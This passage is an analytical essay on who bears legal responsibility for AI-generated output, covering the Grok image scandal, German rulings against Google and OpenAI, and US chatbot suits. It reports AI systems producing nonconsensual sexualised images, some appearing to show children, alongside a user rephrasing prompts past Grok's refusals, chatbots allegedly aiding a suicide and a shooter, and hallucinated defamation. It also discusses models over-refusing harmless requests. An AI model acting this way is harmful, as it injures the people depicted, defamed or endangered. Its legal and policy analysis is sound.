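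On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the judges rehear the case and change the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

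## When an AI company blames the user: chatbots and generated answers in court

The Pentagon wanted a model that would carry out any lawful order. The builder of an assistant that only carried out orders could make the last version of the neutral tool claim, that the user is the author of whatever the assistant produces and is therefore responsible for it.

The argument works for dictation. If a manager dictates a letter word for word, it is the manager's letter, whoever typed it. But if the manager only tells a secretary to "write something nasty to my landlord", the idea is still the manager's, but the secretary has to think of the insults. Most requests to an AI assistant are of this second kind, so the user is rarely the only author.

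### The Grok images of January 2026

On 24 December 2025 Musk announced that people on X could use Grok to edit pictures on the site. According to a timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they didn't need the consent of whoever had posted the picture. Within days, many users were asking Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and some of the photographs showed children. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

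Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the *New York Times* report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The post probably helped, but the feature was new and the craze had already begun, so it is hard to say how much of the rise he caused.

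The *Times* used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk once sued, found a higher share in a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. If the same shares held for all 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

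The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted adults in swimwear as sexualised and, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, did not look at the requests or the original photographs, or determine who had consented. Some of the pictures may show consenting adults or people who don't exist. But even if only a tenth of the *Times*'s 1.8 million were pictures of real women who hadn't agreed, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) had 43,000 videos at its peak.

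Musk first responded publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji. The next day he replied to DogeDesigner's pen comparison with his warning to users. On 14 January, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero", and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. The estimates don't strictly contradict him, because they weren't limited to nudity, but an image of a child can be abusive without nudity.

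X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. Six days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. Later that month, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

Governments mostly treated the company, as well as its users, as responsible for the images. India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about them. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026), California, the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and Ireland's data protection authority opened investigations. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, that the city of Baltimore sued under consumer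 protection law, and that the EU has since agreed to ban intimate deepfakes made without consent.

### How Grok differs from a pen

The pen comparison can be checked one feature at a time. Ordinary photo-editing software is a useful third case because people have long used it to make fake pictures.

| | Pen | Ordinary photo editor | Grok on X in early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the content? | The writer | Almost entirely the user | The user supplies the photograph and the idea, and Grok supplies the rest |
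| Can it refuse? | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Who publishes the result? | The writer | The user | Grok's own account |

A photograph of a clothed woman doesn't show what she looks like undressed. When a user asks Grok to undress her, it has to invent her body, using what it learned from images that xAI chose for training. The company can also influence the result without users seeing how. Salvaggio describes "shadow prompting", in which software rewrites a user's request before the model acts on it. He also points out that xAI told Grok, in its published system prompt, that "teenage" or "girl" in a request does not necessarily mean that somebody is underage. He suspects this weakened the warnings about child abuse, which is plausible, though he didn't test it.

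Grok could also refuse requests, and xAI decided which ones. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to put people in photographs into revealing clothes. In January xAI changed what Grok would refuse, a kind of control that a pen maker does not have over pens it has sold. Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

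The comparison is weakest on publication, because when a user tagged Grok under somebody's photograph, Grok posted the altered picture as a public reply. One woman suing xAI in San José says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexualised version, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Musk said users would be punished "as if they upload" illegal content, but Grok's account had posted the pictures. This objection doesn't apply when someone makes a picture in Grok's private app and shares it himself.

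The comparison is right that the user chose the victim. A better one might be with an automated print shop whose owner sets the machines to accept nearly any order and displays the results in his window. A customer who orders a picture of a stranger undressed behaves badly, but so does the owner if he knows about such orders and keeps filling them. No xAI employee looked at each of 4.4 million requests, and the company may not have known about the first bad ones. But it can hardly have been unaware of the problem by 2 January, when India complained and Musk reacted with an emoji.

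### xAI sues a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina who already faced criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's warning from January, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The company alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false names, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children, and kept rewording his requests when Grok refused them.

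xAI had taken a user to court before Harwood. In January Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company over deepfakes of her, and it countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. She argues that the terms are irrelevant because she is suing over what other people made, not over her own use of the site (Fortune, 2026).

If xAI's account of Harwood is true, he is very much to blame. But the account helps xAI less than it seems to. In the landlord example, it mattered whether the burglar smashed a sound lock or walked through a door that didn't lock. By xAI's own description, Harwood kept rephrasing his request until he got past the safeguards. No filter will stop everybody, but one that fails when someone rephrases a request often enough offers little protection.

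The company also wants Harwood to pay its costs if his victims sue it, under a clause in its terms of service that requires users to cover such losses (discussed in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). This request implies that the victims might have a claim against xAI, since otherwise it would have little to pass on except legal fees. Like X's terms, the clause can't bind victims who never agreed to it.

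xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). If the company's own figures are even roughly right, it has done more to police its users than a pen maker could. In a separate lawsuit, a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age 11, and that xAI reported only the innocent original and then ignored investigators who asked for the rest. No court has yet ruled on her allegations.

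### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews made false claims about two German publishing companies. When users searched for a publisher's name with a word for "scam", the overview began "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The model had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention them.

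The publishers complained on 2 February, and eight days later a search still produced a similar text, according to PPC Land (2026). They went to the Munich Regional Court, where Google argued that the overview wasn't its own statement because a search engine merely displays third-party information automatically. On that view, Google had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, roughly the rule German courts apply to ordinary search results (TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*).

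On 28 May 2026 the court rejected this argument and granted most of the injunction. It had three grounds for treating the text as Google's own:

1. *Google's system wrote the text.* It didn't list links or quote from pages. It answered the question in its own words and arranged the answer under headings that none of the sources had, including advice on what to do.
2. *Some of the claims appeared nowhere else.* No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court gave this ground the most weight.
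3. *The publishers would otherwise have had little protection.* They couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, many victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to sue.

The second ground seems decisive, because there was no third party whose information Google could have been displaying. The third ground is weaker by itself, because the lack of anyone else to sue doesn't make a company the author of a statement. Kenneth Zeran, for example, had nobody else to sue, but AOL had not written the advertisements.

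Google also argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was a complete answer that gave readers no reason to check it, and that if everyone regarded such answers as unreliable, the feature would lose much of its use. German press law takes a similar view of headlines, since many people read only the front page. Checking the links may not help much either, since an analysis for the *New York Times* found that the linked sources didn't support 56% of the overviews' correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

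The court was less convincing on free speech. It gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing an opinion because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't reflect anyone's conviction. That is hard to reconcile with its treatment of the overview as Google's own statement in the publishers' claim. The inconsistency probably didn't change the result, since German law gives little protection to an opinion based on invented facts, whoever holds it.

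The publishers lost on two points, one of them about a sentence that neither overview contained. The injunction is also provisional. Google had a month to appeal and said in June that the decision was "not yet final", but TCI Law could not say whether Google had appealed.

Other German courts are moving the same way. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different laws, and notes that the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamburg case concerned Grok, which had falsely written that a campaign group lived on taxpayers' money. In Frankfurt, a surgeon lost because Google's overview was not false, although the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false one.

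### Song lyrics and the person who asked for them

Another chamber of the Munich court had decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. The problem in that case was that the output matched its sources too closely, whereas Google's overview was unlawful because it didn't match its own. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs when someone simply asked for them.

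OpenAI argued that the user was responsible, because ChatGPT produces text only in response to a prompt. The court disagreed, because the prompts were short and contained none of the lyrics, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the model and run the service. The court also held that the model had memorised the songs, and that this was itself a form of copying. But it rejected GEMA's separate complaint that garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which wasn't final.

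The court's emphasis on simple prompts is sensible, and it leaves some room for blaming users. If a user pastes in a whole song and asks for a copy with the spelling corrected, the lyrics plainly come from the user. If a user gives only the song's title and asks for the words, the lyrics that GEMA's members wrote come from OpenAI's model. A user who spends an evening tricking a model into reciting a novel is somewhere between the two.

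### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from liability only for information that somebody else provided. It may not protect an AI company, because a chatbot's sentences come from the company's own model. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, says that it doesn't cover what Grok generates, according to Gizmodo. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in the Gonzalez case, Justice Gorsuch likewise suggested that a program that writes poems or polemics does more than select other people's material.

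This is probably right for most generated text, but not all of it. Under the neutral tools test, an assistant should keep the protection if it only fixes the commas in a user's libellous email, like the editor in Judge Kozinski's example, but not if it invents the libel. A summary of a libellous web page is harder to classify, because the accusation comes from the page but the wording and emphasis come from the model.

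According to Semafor, Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for OpenAI's product. But two years later, when the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company listed Section 230 among its defences.

### Speech or product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, two of its founders and Google. She alleged that the app was addictive by design and lacked proper safeguards for children.

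The company argued that the First Amendment bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). It relied largely on its users' right to receive the characters' messages, because if it had claimed the messages as its own speech, it could hardly have denied being their author. The argument is reasonable, since a reader may have a right to a book even if its author is dead or unknown.

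In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the lawsuit. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its defects, such as failing to check users' ages, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an early appeal.

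Conway's distinction resembles the one American judges draw between a social media feed's design and its content, but design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. Autoplay works the same way whatever the video is about. But if a chatbot character tells a lonely boy that it loves him, the message is both an idea and a result of how the company trained the character.

No higher court has ruled on the matter in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. When the court decided whether Garcia's case could proceed, it assumed that her allegations were true, so nobody has found that the app caused her son's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues that Congress should give chatbot companies a duty of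 care towards children. A bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley would go further and apply product liability law to AI systems generally (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

### The misuse defence in Raine

OpenAI blamed the user more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that to the extent anything "caused" his death, his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT contributed to it. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.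 Both accounts are the parties' claims, not court findings.

The argument from the terms of service is weak. Teenagers often use websites without asking their parents, so a rule against it offers little protection. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so it is hard for the company to argue that what happened in one was unforeseeable. The repeated advice to seek help is a better argument because it suggests that OpenAI had taken real precautions, though its strength depends on what else ChatGPT wrote to him.

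### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The man accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there and has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that it told him a shooting would get more media attention if it involved several children. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate.

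In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company either, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

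OpenAI's argument about foreseeability is a serious one. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) says that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that didn't obviously show murderous intent. Thousands of students might ask when the student union is busiest so they can avoid the lunch queue, and the question looks sinister only to someone who knows about the shooting.

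A duty to alert the police would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a million people have conversations mentioning both guns and a crowded place, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would report nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one report in a thousand would be correct. OpenAI could have a person read the flagged conversations first, but then users would have to accept that strangers at the company might read what they write about guns.

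This objection is much weaker against a duty to answer carefully. ChatGPT could decline to explain what makes a massacre newsworthy without reporting anyone, and the few criminologists who want to know could look it up. An assistant can also draw on the whole conversation, unlike a librarian who answers one question from each of twenty visitors. The court needs the full record to judge whether Ikner's questions looked dangerous together.

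### What liability would do to everyone else

Both defences rest on the idea that a user's deliberate act was the real cause of the harm. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide or crime, though they make exceptions when the danger was foreseeable. FIRE argues that existing law already lets victims of the Grok images sue the people who made them and, in limited cases, developers. It has a point, since the person who chose the victim should be held liable first. But many of those users are anonymous, and some have no money.

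Companies also have good reason to warn that liability would make assistants refuse lawful requests. The safest way to obey the Munich ruling would be for an assistant to write nothing negative about any person or company. TCI Law observes that such an assistant would be useless to someone who needs a blunt answer about whether a suspicious email is a scam. Models already refuse harmless requests for computer code, and they will refuse more of them if companies face lawsuits for wrong answers but no penalty for wrong refusals.

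In September 2026, Florida's attorney general sought an even broader remedy, asking a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The halt would affect hundreds of millions of people who have never asked ChatGPT about anything violent.

The size of this danger depends on the legal rule. The Munich court thought that Google could compare an overview with the pages it cites. That check is fairly easy, and it would have caught the error about the publishers without making Google avoid the subject of scams. Checking an answer that cites nothing would be much harder, as would predicting what a stranger will do with a true answer.

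### A case that OpenAI won

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for libel.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), for several independent reasons:

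- Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he established within about an hour and a half that the story was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, and he had no evidence of this.
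- He had suffered no loss, since Riehl never published the accusation.

The different facts of the two cases help explain why the Georgia court gave weight to warnings while the Munich court gave almost none to users' ability to check. Riehl was a journalist who had seen several warnings and had the real document. The people who searched for the publishers saw a confident "Yes" at the top of a page they were used to trusting. (Google's overviews now end with a note in small grey text that they may include mistakes, but it is unclear whether the note was there at the time.) Neither court accepted that the user had written the false statement. OpenAI won because nobody had believed the statement and it had not harmed Walters.

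Actual malice is hard to prove when no human wrote the statement. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to do so in a pending libel suit against Google. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls his theory "sensational" because it relies on what a Google chatbot allegedly revealed about the company. But the lawsuit's main complaint is that Google's AI makes things up, which makes the chatbot's output hard to rely on as evidence.
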